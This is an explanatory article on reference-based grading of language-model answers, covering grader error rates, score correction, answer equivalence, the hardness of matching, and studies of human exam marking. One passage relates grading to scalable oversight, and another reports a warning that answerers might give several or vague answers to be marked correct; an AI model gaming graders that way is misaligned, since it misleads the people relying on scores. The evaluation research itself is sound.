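# How well weak models judge whether a strong model's answer matches a reference

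## Grading an answer against a reference

In reference-based grading, a grader (a person, a program or a language model) receives a question, a reference answer that is treated as correct, and a candidate answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. Teachers grade this way when they use an answer key, and developers of language models do so when they have one model grade another's output. The grading model is often the less capable of the two. Whether its verdicts can be trusted depends largely on how much it must still work out for itself once it has the reference.

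In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tell their graders to accept a number only if it differs from the reference by less than 1% of the mean of the two. One item they print comes from MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions used to test language models. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen, at 298 K and 1 bar, doubles its volume in an isothermal reversible expansion. The reference answer is 0 J/K. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, applied the ideal-gas formula and got 2.89 J/K. The difference is 200% of the mean, so the verdict is "no match".

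Gemma correctly calculates that the gas gains about 2.9 J/K of entropy. But the question asks for the total change, which is 0 because the surroundings lose exactly what the gas gains in a reversible process. A grader with the reference only has to see that 2.89 is not 0. Without the reference, it would have to notice that "total" includes the surroundings, which the answerer (the model that produced the candidate answer) missed.

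Matching means deciding whether a candidate answer is equivalent to the reference, given the question. Unaided grading means deciding whether the candidate is correct without seeing a reference. People confuse the two because both end in "right" or "wrong", and because researchers use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) for either. Chandak and colleagues separate them formally, using the set of all correct answers to a question. An unaided grader must decide whether the candidate belongs to that set, while a matcher only has to decide whether it is equivalent to one known member. The verdicts are the same when the question has a single correct answer, however worded, and the reference is that answer. They can differ for a task such as "draw a graph that contains a cycle", where a correct candidate may look nothing like the reference and where checking for a cycle is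 easier than comparing two graphs.

Choosing the better of two answers yields a win rate, whereas grading answers one at a time yields an estimate of accuracy (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). A grader can correctly prefer the less bad of two wrong answers, so a model could win most of its comparisons and still be wrong most of the time. How well language models pick the better of two answers is therefore weak evidence of how well they can judge whether an answer matches a reference.

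### Kinds of grader and what people use them for

String comparison takes the least computation of any grading method, but it is also the most brittle. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but different as text. Symbolic algebra programs such as Math-Verify can recognize that such answers are equal. They extract the final answer from a response, parse it as mathematics, standardize the notation and test whether it equals the reference, within a numerical tolerance if necessary. The results depend heavily on the programs' settings. In one audit that the survey reports, four configurations of widely used programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference.

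Algebra programs can do nothing with a sentence. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, a set of expert-written science problems from OpenAI, include a biology question about gene splicing whose reference answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". Someone who writes "how fast the polymerase moves along the gene" has given the same answer in words that no parser of equations will recognise. For such cases developers prompt a general language model. The prompt that Chandak and colleagues wrote requires a candidate to contain at least as much information as the reference, so that "Labrador" passes where the reference is "dog", and it tells the model to judge the match only and leave correctness alone. (What ought to count as equivalent is a question of its own, and a less tidy one than the entropy item suggests.)

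Developers can also train a model, usually a fairly small one, only to grade answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) cites two examples: General-Verifier, which reasons step by step before giving its verdict, and a grader that the developers of Kimi k1.5 fine-tuned on a large body of grading data. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compares the various kinds of grader on four collections of answers with known verdicts.

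| Grader | Kind | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | string rule | 57.4% |
| Math-Verify | symbolic algebra program | 65.8% |
| xVerify-8B | model trained to grade | 84.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | model trained to grade | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, benchmarks' own prompts | prompted model | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with AutoVerifier's prompt and code | prompted model plus rules | 93.1% |

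Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, since Zhao and colleagues took the trained graders' figures from earlier reports. The gap between rules and models is more meaningful. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found it even within mathematics, when the answers were equations, matrices or piecewise functions instead of plain numbers. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed and had people decide which was right, and o3 was right in 94% of them. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it doesn't show how often Math-Verify and o3 were both wrong in the same way.

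Rules are still useful because most of their mistakes are rejections of correct answers, so their acceptances are more reliable than their rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based graders accept are correct, but the graders accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. A common arrangement is therefore to run the rule first and send the answers it rejects to a language model. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a grader for search questions that calls a language model only if the candidate doesn't exactly match an accepted answer. In the system that Zhao and colleagues built, rules of this kind cut calls to the language model by about a third.

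These graders have two main uses. One is scoring benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks avoid the need for matching by offering multiple choice, but a model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options of MMLU-Pro with the questions removed, and it picked the right option 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Free-form answers prevent this, but they have to be marked. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark answers for FrontierScience, and the top scorer on the short-answer problems was a later model, GPT-5.2, with 77%.

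The other purpose is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several responses to a question, and a grader compares each with the reference and scores it 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. A wrong verdict therefore affects what the model learns, rather than just distorting a benchmark score. Aggarwal and colleagues trained four models this way on 248,000 problems, using a language model as the grader because rule-based grading was too fragile.

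### Weak graders, strong answerers

Here, a grader is weak relative to an answerer if it would answer fewer of the same questions correctly itself. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' shares of correct answers, and it can change a good deal from one set of questions to another. On a benchmark of difficult mathematical expressions, Aggarwal and colleagues report 62.9% for o3 and 55.6% for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, so Qwen grading o3 would face a gap of 7.3 points. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the same models scored 85.6% and 83.3%, a gap of 2.3 points.

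Using weak models to grade strong ones matters beyond benchmarks because it bears on scalable oversight, the problem of how less capable people or models can supervise more capable AI systems. Ordinary supervision depends on the supervisor being able to tell good work from bad, which becomes doubtful once the system can solve problems that the supervisor cannot. Proposed remedies include having models criticise one another's work, splitting a hard task into pieces small enough to check, and using trusted weaker models to watch stronger ones. Matching answers against a reference might let a grader give sound verdicts on answers it could never have produced, but only if someone has first obtained the reference.

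### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader can go wrong in two ways. False acceptance is marking a wrong answer as correct, and its rate, written *a* below, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. False rejection is marking a correct answer as wrong, and its rate *r* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. (Many papers speak of false positives and false negatives, or borrow "specificity" and "sensitivity" from medical testing, which are 1 − *a* and 1 − *r*.)

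The two rates need to be reported separately because different graders err in different directions. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They also report that a trained scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, erred towards strictness, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

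A single figure for agreement hides all this, and it can flatter a useless grader. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and that a grader accepts everything without reading it. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement two graders would reach if each assigned its usual proportion of "correct" and "wrong" verdicts at random. In the example, 90% of the answers are correct and the grader marks every answer "correct", so *P*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0, whereas a perfect grader would get 1.

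Some studies use Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but averages the two graders' proportions before calculating chance agreement. In the example, chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and pi is about −0.05. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because, for a fixed amount of observed agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' overall acceptance rates differ more, and a larger difference shouldn't improve the score. For a good grader, the two statistics are nearly the same.

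Even careful people do not agree perfectly. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference and gave full, half or no credit. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 between pairs of experts, on the border between "substantial" and "almost perfect" on the usual verbal scale. A model that reached 0.80 against one of these experts would agree with that expert about as well as another expert does.

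Kappa depends on the share of answers that are correct, which is a weakness when comparing results across studies. A grader with *a* = 3% and *r* = 5% has a kappa of 0.92 on a set in which half the answers are correct. On the set with 900 correct answers in 1,000, its kappa falls to 0.78, although the grader has not changed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa for this reason, and add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true verdicts are known. They recommend a statistic that uses only the two error rates and can be derived from simple arithmetic about scores.

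### What errors do to a score

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that really are correct. The grader accepts a fraction 1 − *r* of those. It also accepts a fraction *a* of the remaining 1 − *p*, which are wrong. The score that the benchmark reports is the sum:

measured score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

With a false acceptance rate *a* of 3% and a false rejection rate *r* of 5%, a model that is right 2% of the time scores 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.048, or 4.8%. That is more than double its true accuracy, and about three in five of the answers the grader accepted are wrong. With the same grader, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 85.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, grading errors raise low scores and reduce high ones. The crossing point is a true accuracy of *a*/(*a* + *r*), which here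 is 37.5%. On a very hard benchmark, where nearly every answer is wrong, even a small false acceptance rate causes most of the error in the score.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives a more useful form:

measured score = *a* + *Jp*, where *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*

If two models have true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the *a* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured difference is *J*(*p*₁ − *p*₂). Every real difference shrinks by the factor *J*, which statisticians call Youden's index. For the grader with 3% and 5% it is 0.92, so a true lead of ten points shows up as 9.2. For the two graders measured on MATH-500 it is about 0.90 and 0.50, and the same lead would appear as nine points under the rule-based grader and five under the language model. A grader that accepts everything has a *J* of 0 and cannot tell any two models apart. (The same factor governs how fast a model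 learns from noisy grades, at least when the errors are random.)

Collot and colleagues tested *J* as a way of choosing graders by simulating 100,000 choices among three graders. The grader with the highest balanced accuracy, which is *J* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was also the one that best ranked the models in 75% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for the grader with the highest plain accuracy. They drew the graders' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many graders were far worse than any a developer would use, and the advantage may not be as large when choosing between good graders.

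The measured score is a linear function of *p*, so the distortion can be reversed. Solving for *p* gives (measured score − *a*)/*J*, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Applied to the 4.8% above, it returns the original 2%. To use it, someone has to estimate *a* and *r* by checking a sample of verdicts by hand. For a grader with *a* = 30%, *r* = 10% and a measured score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that around 200 checked examples would narrow the true accuracy to an interval ten points wide. A small *J* makes the result less precise, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimates.

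Both the correction and the cancellation of *a* assume that the grader has the same error rates on every model's answers. Suppose instead that two models are each right half the time, and that the grader falsely rejects 5% of correct answers from either but falsely accepts 3% of wrong answers from the first and 10% from the second. The first model then scores 49% and the second 52.5%, a difference due entirely to grading errors. Fiedler measured differences in grading errors between models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where one grader, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with a single pair of error rates can then rank them in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that excludes the correct order. The arithmetic is the same with or without a reference, so comparing a strong model with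 a weaker one requires *a* and *r* for each.

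## What it means for two answers to match

The error rates *a* and *r* assume that every candidate answer has a correct verdict. For example, 2.89 J/K and 0 J/K clearly do not match. Whether 4.14 matches 1 + π depends on what kind of answer the question called for, and someone has to decide that before counting a grader's mistakes.

Matching compares a candidate with only one member of the set of correct answers. It can completely replace unaided grading only if the answers equivalent to the reference are exactly the correct ones. If some equivalent answers are wrong, matching produces false acceptances, which a careful definition of equivalence can prevent. If some correct answers are not equivalent to the reference, it produces false rejections, and the problem is usually the question. For example, if a question asks for a prime number above 100 and the reference is 101, matching will reject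 103 under any ordinary definition of equivalence. When Chandak and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones, they discarded more than half, because the questions often didn't single out one answer without their options.

### Equivalence, given the question

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define equivalence by substitution. A candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions, both of which depend on the question and on the passage that the answer comes from:

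1. It contains at least all the relevant information in the reference.
2. It adds nothing misleading, and no excess of superfluous detail.

Bulian and colleagues applied the definition to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and a candidate answer that a model had taken from the passage. They first judged whether the candidate was a completely different answer from the reference. If it was not, they judged whether it would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. A candidate that passed both steps counted as equivalent. If a candidate failed the second step, raters recorded whether it had an important omission or a misleading addition. In early rounds, Bulian and colleagues had asked only whether the candidate could replace the reference, but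 this confused raters so often that the later instructions spelled out the conditions. The instructions left out the word "equivalence" because people interpret it differently.

With these instructions, two raters chosen at random agreed about a pair 92% of the time. The raters judged 55% of the pairs with different wording to be equivalent. The table below gives five of the pairs and their F1 scores, a common measure of word overlap that runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words).

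| Question | Reference | Candidate | F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 | Yes, because the question supplies "teachers" |
| Who did Tesla think would run the world of the future? | women | Queen Bees | 0 | Yes, because the passage uses it as a metaphor |
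| What, besides sunny days, is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| How do people believe NP and co-NP are related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |

The answer with the highest overlap in the table is wrong. Even identically worded answers may not match. Bulian and colleagues note that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022. By the same reasoning, a reference of "4 months ago" written in June doesn't match a candidate of "4 months ago" written in December, because they refer to different dates.

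Equivalence also differs from paraphrase, because paraphrases mean the same thing whatever the question. "Secondary school" does not mean "secondary school teachers", and the two would not match if the question had been about schools. Two expressions can also have the same value and still not match. "17 × 23" equals 391, but as an answer to "What is 17 × 23?" it only repeats the question. A program that checks only whether the values are equal would accept it.

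Entailment is closer to what Bulian and colleagues mean by "equivalence", even though it runs in only one direction. One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is: "it is a Labrador" entails "it is a dog". Their definition, like the grading prompt from Chandak and colleagues, accepts "Labrador" where the reference is "dog", but rejects "dog" where the reference is "Labrador", because the breed is missing. Bulian and colleagues also trained a small language model to reproduce the raters' verdicts. Its accuracy on their test set fell from 89.7% to 84.6% when they made it treat the two answers symmetrically.

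The definition favours candidates that entail the reference, but such a candidate can be false even when the reference is true. If the reference is "dog" and the animal is a poodle, the candidate "Labrador" entails the reference but is wrong. The definition excludes this answer only through its second condition, as misleading information, and the grader cannot tell from the reference "dog" that the breed is wrong. Entailment in the other direction does guarantee truth, because a candidate that follows from a true reference must also be true, although it may be too vague to be useful.

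Correctness, finally, is a property of one answer, whereas equivalence relates two. A candidate that matches a wrong reference is normally wrong too.

### Hard cases

Zhao and colleagues use 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π to show how much a verdict can depend on unstated assumptions. The two are different answers in a problem that calls for exact computation, but the same answer in an applied problem where everyone expects a rounded value of π. The values differ by about 0.04%, so the 1% tolerance from the entropy question would accept the rounded answer in both problems.

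No single tolerance works for every answer, as these examples with probabilities show. The chance of rolling a double six is 1/36, or about 0.0278. An answer of 0.03 is correctly rounded to two decimal places, but it is about 8% away from the reference, so it fails the 1% rule. The same rule is far too loose for probabilities near 1. If the reference gives a machine part a 0.9999 chance of surviving and the candidate gives it 0.999, the two differ by only 0.09%, but the candidate's answer implies a failure rate ten times as high. When the reference is 0, as in the entropy question, any other number differs from it by 200% of their mean, even a rounding error of 0.000001.

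Small differences also add up. Under the 1% rule, 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 does not match 101.8. A developer who adds accepted candidates to the list of references will therefore widen the range of accepted answers without meaning to.

*Units.* In one example that Zhao and colleagues used to build their grader, the question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is 6.79 Nm. An answer of 6.79 matches because the question specifies the unit. If it didn't, the number alone would be incomplete. An answer converted to another unit usually matches too. Bulian and colleagues count a sea-level rise of 0.5–1.4 m as the same answer as 50–140 cm, provided that the question doesn't specify a unit. But a program that reduces every unit to kilograms, metres and seconds will also wrongly accept 6.79 J for the torque, because the joule, a unit of energy, has the same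 dimensions as the newton metre.

*More specific and more general answers.* If the reference gives a year and the candidate gives a full date in that year, the candidate contains everything in the reference, but a grader must judge the day as if there were no reference. This seldom mattered in SQuAD, where the models copied their answers from a passage that the raters could read. A model that writes freely can invent an exact date or a middle name, and Bulian and colleagues found in a small experiment that their trained grader generally accepted such additions. A more general answer may be true but too vague for the question. For example, "in the nineteenth century" fully answers a question about the century but is a poor answer to one about the year.

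When a candidate gives several answers, a grader has to know how many the question allows before it can judge them. If the reference is 12, most people would reject "12 or 15", because only one value can be right and the candidate does not commit to it. For the equation *x*² = 4, "2 or −2" is the full answer and "2" is incomplete. Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which names two real causes of acquired immunodeficiency, where the reference was just "HIV/AIDS". Chandak and colleagues warn that an answerer might offer several answers, or a vague one, in the hope of being marked correct, though they did not test this. When a response contains conflicting final values, the rules in Zhao and colleagues' system leave the decision to a language model.

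A model can give the right answer but add something false. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, it might reply "Canberra, the country's largest city", although Sydney is larger. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would accept this reply, but a rater applying the second condition strictly could reject it as misleading. Either policy is defensible, but a grader can apply the lenient one with only the reference, while the strict one requires some knowledge of Australian cities.

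Conventions like these account for much of the disagreement between today's better graders and the benchmarks that test them. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 80 verdicts on which their system still differed from the benchmark's label, and attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguity and 27 to the grader. They may have been generous to their own system, but even a much harsher count would leave many cases in which the right verdict was in doubt.

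### Is matching always easier than solving or checking?

Bulian and colleagues conjecture that their small trained grader did well because comparing a candidate with a known true answer is much simpler than answering the question. Chandak and colleagues support a similar view with an argument about idealised solvers. If all the correct answers to a question are equivalent, then anyone who can solve the question and match answers can also check a candidate, by matching it against their own solution. Someone who can only check candidates may need far more work to solve the question, because they may have to try possible answers one by one, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. This argument doesn't establish that matching is easy. How hard it is depends on what kind of object the answers are.

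Suppose a question asks for the integral of −ln(1 − *x*)/*x* from 0 to 1. The reference is π²/6, and the candidate has stopped at 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of 1/*n*² over all positive integers. Whether an infinite sum is an acceptable answer again depends on the question. The two are equal, but this is a theorem that Euler found in 1734, after other mathematicians had tried for more than eighty years. A grader must know or prove the theorem to be certain that the answers are equal, but it can get strong evidence from arithmetic. The first 1,000 terms add up to about 1.643935, and the remaining terms contribute between 1/1001 and 1/1000, so the whole sum lies between 1.644933 and 1.644935, and π²/6 is about 1.644934.

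When a grader compares two answers numerically, a difference larger than the possible calculation error proves that they are unequal, but agreement could be a coincidence. The number *e*^(π√163) is not a whole number, though it is within a trillionth of 262,537,412,640,768,744. Telling them apart takes about 30 significant digits, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16. A grader that compares decimals carefully will therefore make false acceptances but no false rejections. Coincidences this close are very rare unless somebody looks for them. In the integral question, the reference saves little work, because a computer could estimate the integral directly and compare the result with the candidate answer.

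For polynomials, a grader can put a number on the risk of coincidence. Suppose that the reference is (*x* + *y*)³ and the candidate is *x*³ + *y*³, a common mistake. Substituting *x* = 2 and *y* = 5 gives 343 and 133, which settles the matter. An unlucky choice such as *x* = 0 would have hidden the difference, but the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often that can happen. If two different polynomials have degree at most *d*, and a grader picks each variable's value at random from a set of *N* numbers, the polynomials agree with probability at most

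*d*/*N*

Here *d* is 3, so with *N* = 1,000 a single random test misses the error at most 0.3% of the time, and three independent tests all miss it less than once in 30 million. Multiplying everything out would give certainty, but it can be too slow to be practical. The product (*x*₁ + *y*₁)(*x*₂ + *y*₂)…(*x*₃₀ + *y*₃₀) has over a billion terms when expanded, but evaluating it at one point takes only 30 additions and 29 multiplications. A weak language model that can run code could run the random tests in a few lines.

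A small change in the type of answer can make matching harder. Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contrasts polynomials with logical formulas. Random substitution quickly reveals whether an algebraic expression is nonzero. For formulas made of ANDs and ORs, with negated inputs allowed, the corresponding problem is to decide whether the formula is ever true. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. If a reference reads "these conditions can never all hold" and the candidate is a long logical formula, checking whether they match may require solving such a problem.

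For somewhat richer formulas, no method works in every case, however slow. In 1968 Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from a variable *x*, rational numbers, π and the logarithm of 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all *x*. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can decide equality for all of them either. A program can eventually detect any unequal pair by trying more and more values of *x* with growing precision, so it must be impossible for a program to confirm every equal pair. An algebra program such as Math-Verify will therefore fail on some equal pairs, however much its developers improve it. The theorem concerns all expressions of this type, but most that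 appear in exams are easy, such as sin²*x* + cos²*x*, which any decent algebra program can confirm is 1.

For some questions, checking the candidate directly is simpler than comparing it with the reference. For example, sin²*x* and −cos²*x* are both correct integrals of 2 sin *x* cos *x*. A grader that subtracts one from the other gets 1 instead of 0, and has to allow for the fact that correct integrals can differ by a constant. A grader that ignores the reference can differentiate the candidate and check whether the result is 2 sin *x* cos *x*.

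The gap is wider when the question asks for any object with a certain property. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a cycle is a closed loop of lines. Drawing a graph that contains a cycle is trivial, since a triangle will do. Checking the answer is nearly as easy. A grader can keep deleting points that have at most one line attached until none are left to delete, and if anything remains, the graph contains a cycle. But to match the drawing against a reference graph, the grader would have to decide whether some relabelling of the points turns one graph into the other, and two graphs with 20 points have about 2.4 billion billion possible relabellings.

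Chandak and colleagues describe this comparison, known as the graph isomorphism problem, as NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has proved that, and most experts doubt it. Babai (2018) explains in *Groups, Graphs, Algorithms* that theorists do not expect the problem to be NP-complete, but they know of no algorithm that solves it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the graphs' size. According to a page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, if the problem were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse.

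The best general algorithm for graph isomorphism is László Babai's. He announced it in 2015, withdrew his claim about its speed on January 4, 2017, and announced a repair five days later, as Quanta Magazine (2015) noted in an update to its report. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the graphs' size but far more slowly than an exponential. AI systems have since settled many old questions in theoretical computer science, but graph isomorphism is not among the 40 groups of results in that field that *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as of October 7, 2026. In practice, programs often compare graphs quickly, and they would easily handle any graph a person could draw by hand.

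Even a perfect, instant comparison with the reference can give the wrong verdict when the question asks for any graph that contains a cycle. If the reference is a square and the candidate is a triangle, the graphs are different but both are correct. Chandak and colleagues give a similar example, a question asking for a graph in which the shortest path between two points has a prescribed length. The question's author would have to list every distinct graph that qualifies, and there are infinitely many if the number of points is unlimited. Treating all graphs that contain a cycle as equivalent would prevent the false rejections in the first example, but the grader would then be checking the candidate without using the reference.

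Computer programs are the most common answers of this type. Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs always produce the same output. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest running the candidate program instead of matching it against a reference. Failing even one valid test proves that a program is wrong, though passing a set of tests doesn't prove that it is correct.

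## What research on grading students' short answers found

Teachers and exam boards were matching answers against references long before language models existed, and researchers have measured how well they do it. In British exams, the reference is a mark scheme, which lists the acceptable answers to each question and the marks they earn. Examiners apply it under a principal examiner, whose marks count as correct.

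### Human graders with a shared mark scheme

Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, tested how much a grader needs to know about the subject. Five groups of seven to nine people graded the same 50 answers to each of 23 questions from an IGCSE biology exam, which students usually take at about 16. Everyone used the original mark scheme and practised first. Experienced examiners gave exactly the principal examiner's mark 94% of the time, compared with 92% for biology teachers who had never marked exams, 89% for biology graduates, 88% for graduates in other subjects, and 87% for people with no university education.

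Nearly all of the difference came from ten of the questions. In earlier research at Cambridge, examiners thought aloud while grading, and the researchers separated quick strategies, such as matching a letter or scanning for a number, from slower ones, such as evaluating an explanation. On the 13 biology questions that needed only quick strategies, all five groups were almost perfect. If agreement on those questions had been 100%, the averages would imply agreement on the other ten of about 86% for the examiners and 70% for the people without a degree.

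A grader's highest qualification in any subject predicted accuracy better than their highest qualification in a relevant subject. Suto and Nádas think the most likely explanation is that the main skill in grading is following a mark scheme as its author intended.

Other studies of school exams also found that expertise mattered less than one might expect. *The 'Marking Expertise' projects* (Suto and Nadas, 2007) compared experienced maths and physics examiners with graduates who had never taught or marked. The two groups differed significantly on one of 20 maths questions and two of 13 physics questions. All of these graders had a relevant degree, so the comparison tests experience, not subject knowledge. *A Rasch analysis of the quality of marking of GCSE Science* (Pointer) found that marking outside their own specialism made little difference for science examiners. *The effect of marker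 background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) compared 97 English examiners with trainee teachers, English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other disciplines. The groups were equally accurate overall, but the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates.

The type of question matters at least as much as the grader's background. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2008) compared examiners' marks with their team leaders' marks on 1,012 questions and part-questions from 38 exam papers. They agreed 99.4% of the time on one-mark questions with a single fixed answer, and 96.7% of the time on one-mark questions where students could express a correct point in various ways. These figures may be a little high, since the team leaders were checking colleagues' work and may have seen the first mark.

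Agreement on the more open type of question fell steadily as the number of marks rose, to 85.0% for six marks. That is roughly the 82% expected if each mark were a separate decision with a 3.3% risk of error (0.967⁶ ≈ 0.82).

Agreement was also lower when the mark scheme listed more acceptable points than there were marks, because the examiner had more comparisons to make and could get any of them wrong. Bramley gives the example of a question that asks for two types of rock and accepts igneous, sedimentary or metamorphic. Asking for two types "other than igneous" would remove the problem, but it would be unfair to a student who knows igneous and only one other. Fixed-answer questions also had lower agreement when the scheme listed specific wrong answers, perhaps because an examiner who is matching by eye sees the student's words in the scheme and awards the mark.

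In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues had experienced examiners discuss 64 biology answers and 56 English answers, most of which had divided graders. Some of the disagreements came from carelessness or from ignoring the mark scheme. But examiners were unsure what the student meant in most of the biology answers, and unsure what the mark scheme counted as good for most of the English answers. More than one mark may be legitimate for such answers.

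Small disagreements over marks can add up to a different grade. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira estimated how often students in England get the grade that senior examiners' marks would give them. They used 16.4 million marks that exam boards had collected to monitor their examiners, mostly by slipping answers that senior examiners had already marked into their work. The probability of getting that grade ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The test is strict because it treats the senior examiners' mark as the only legitimate one.

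### From word overlap to language models

The simplest way to automate grading is to count the words an answer shares with the reference, but word overlap is a poor guide to meaning, as the SQuAD examples showed. If a question asks why a bulb is lit and the reference is "the bulb is in a closed path with the battery", a student who writes "there's an unbroken loop through the battery" is right but shares few words with the reference.

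Much of the field's history consists of attempts to get around this problem. "The Eras and Trends of Automatic Short Answer Grading" (Burrows, Gurevych and Stein, 2015) divides that history into five eras. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) lists them as concept mapping, information extraction, corpus-based similarity, machine learning and evaluation. Concept-mapping programs broke the reference into ideas, such as "closed path" and "battery", and looked for each one in the answer. Information-extraction programs relied on patterns, often written by hand, so somebody had to think of "loop" in advance. Corpus-based programs used large collections of text to estimate that "loop" and "path" are related. Machine-learning programs combined many such clues and learned how to weight them from answers that people had graded. In the evaluation era, shared datasets and competitions let researchers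 compare their programs on the same answers.

Language models then replaced most of the hand-built clues. By 2019 researchers were training BERT, an early Google language model, on graded answers so that it could grade new ones. Newer general chat models can grade without this training if a developer describes the task in a prompt.

### New answers, new questions, new subjects

The best-known competition was SemEval-2013 Task 7, which Dzikovska and colleagues organised. One of its two datasets, Beetle, covers basic electricity. The other, SciEntsBank, has nearly 11,000 student answers to 197 science questions in 15 domains. Programs had to compare a student's answer with a reference and label it, in the simplest version of the task, as correct or incorrect. There were three tests:

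- *New answers.* The program had trained on other students' graded answers to the same questions.
- *New questions.* The questions were new, but the program had trained on others in the same subject.
- *New subjects.* Nothing in the training data came from the same domain. Only SciEntsBank had this test.

The entrants generally scored lower on new questions and new subjects than on new answers. A program trained on 40 graded answers to the question about the bulb can learn that students who mention a loop tend to get the mark, and it may hardly need the reference. For a new question, it has only the reference and what it learned about comparing answers in general. The tests with new questions and subjects are therefore much better evidence of how well a program matches answers to a reference, because a program that matches badly can still score high on new answers.

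Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, asked GPT-4o to mark answers without giving it a reference. On SciEntsBank, the correlation between its marks and human marks was 0.60. It rose to 0.70 when the prompt included five randomly chosen graded answers to the same question, and to 0.77 when a program picked the five most similar to the answer being marked. On a set of computer science questions, similar examples raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Each graded example works as a small reference, and a graded wrong answer can show the model a mistake that the official reference doesn't mention.

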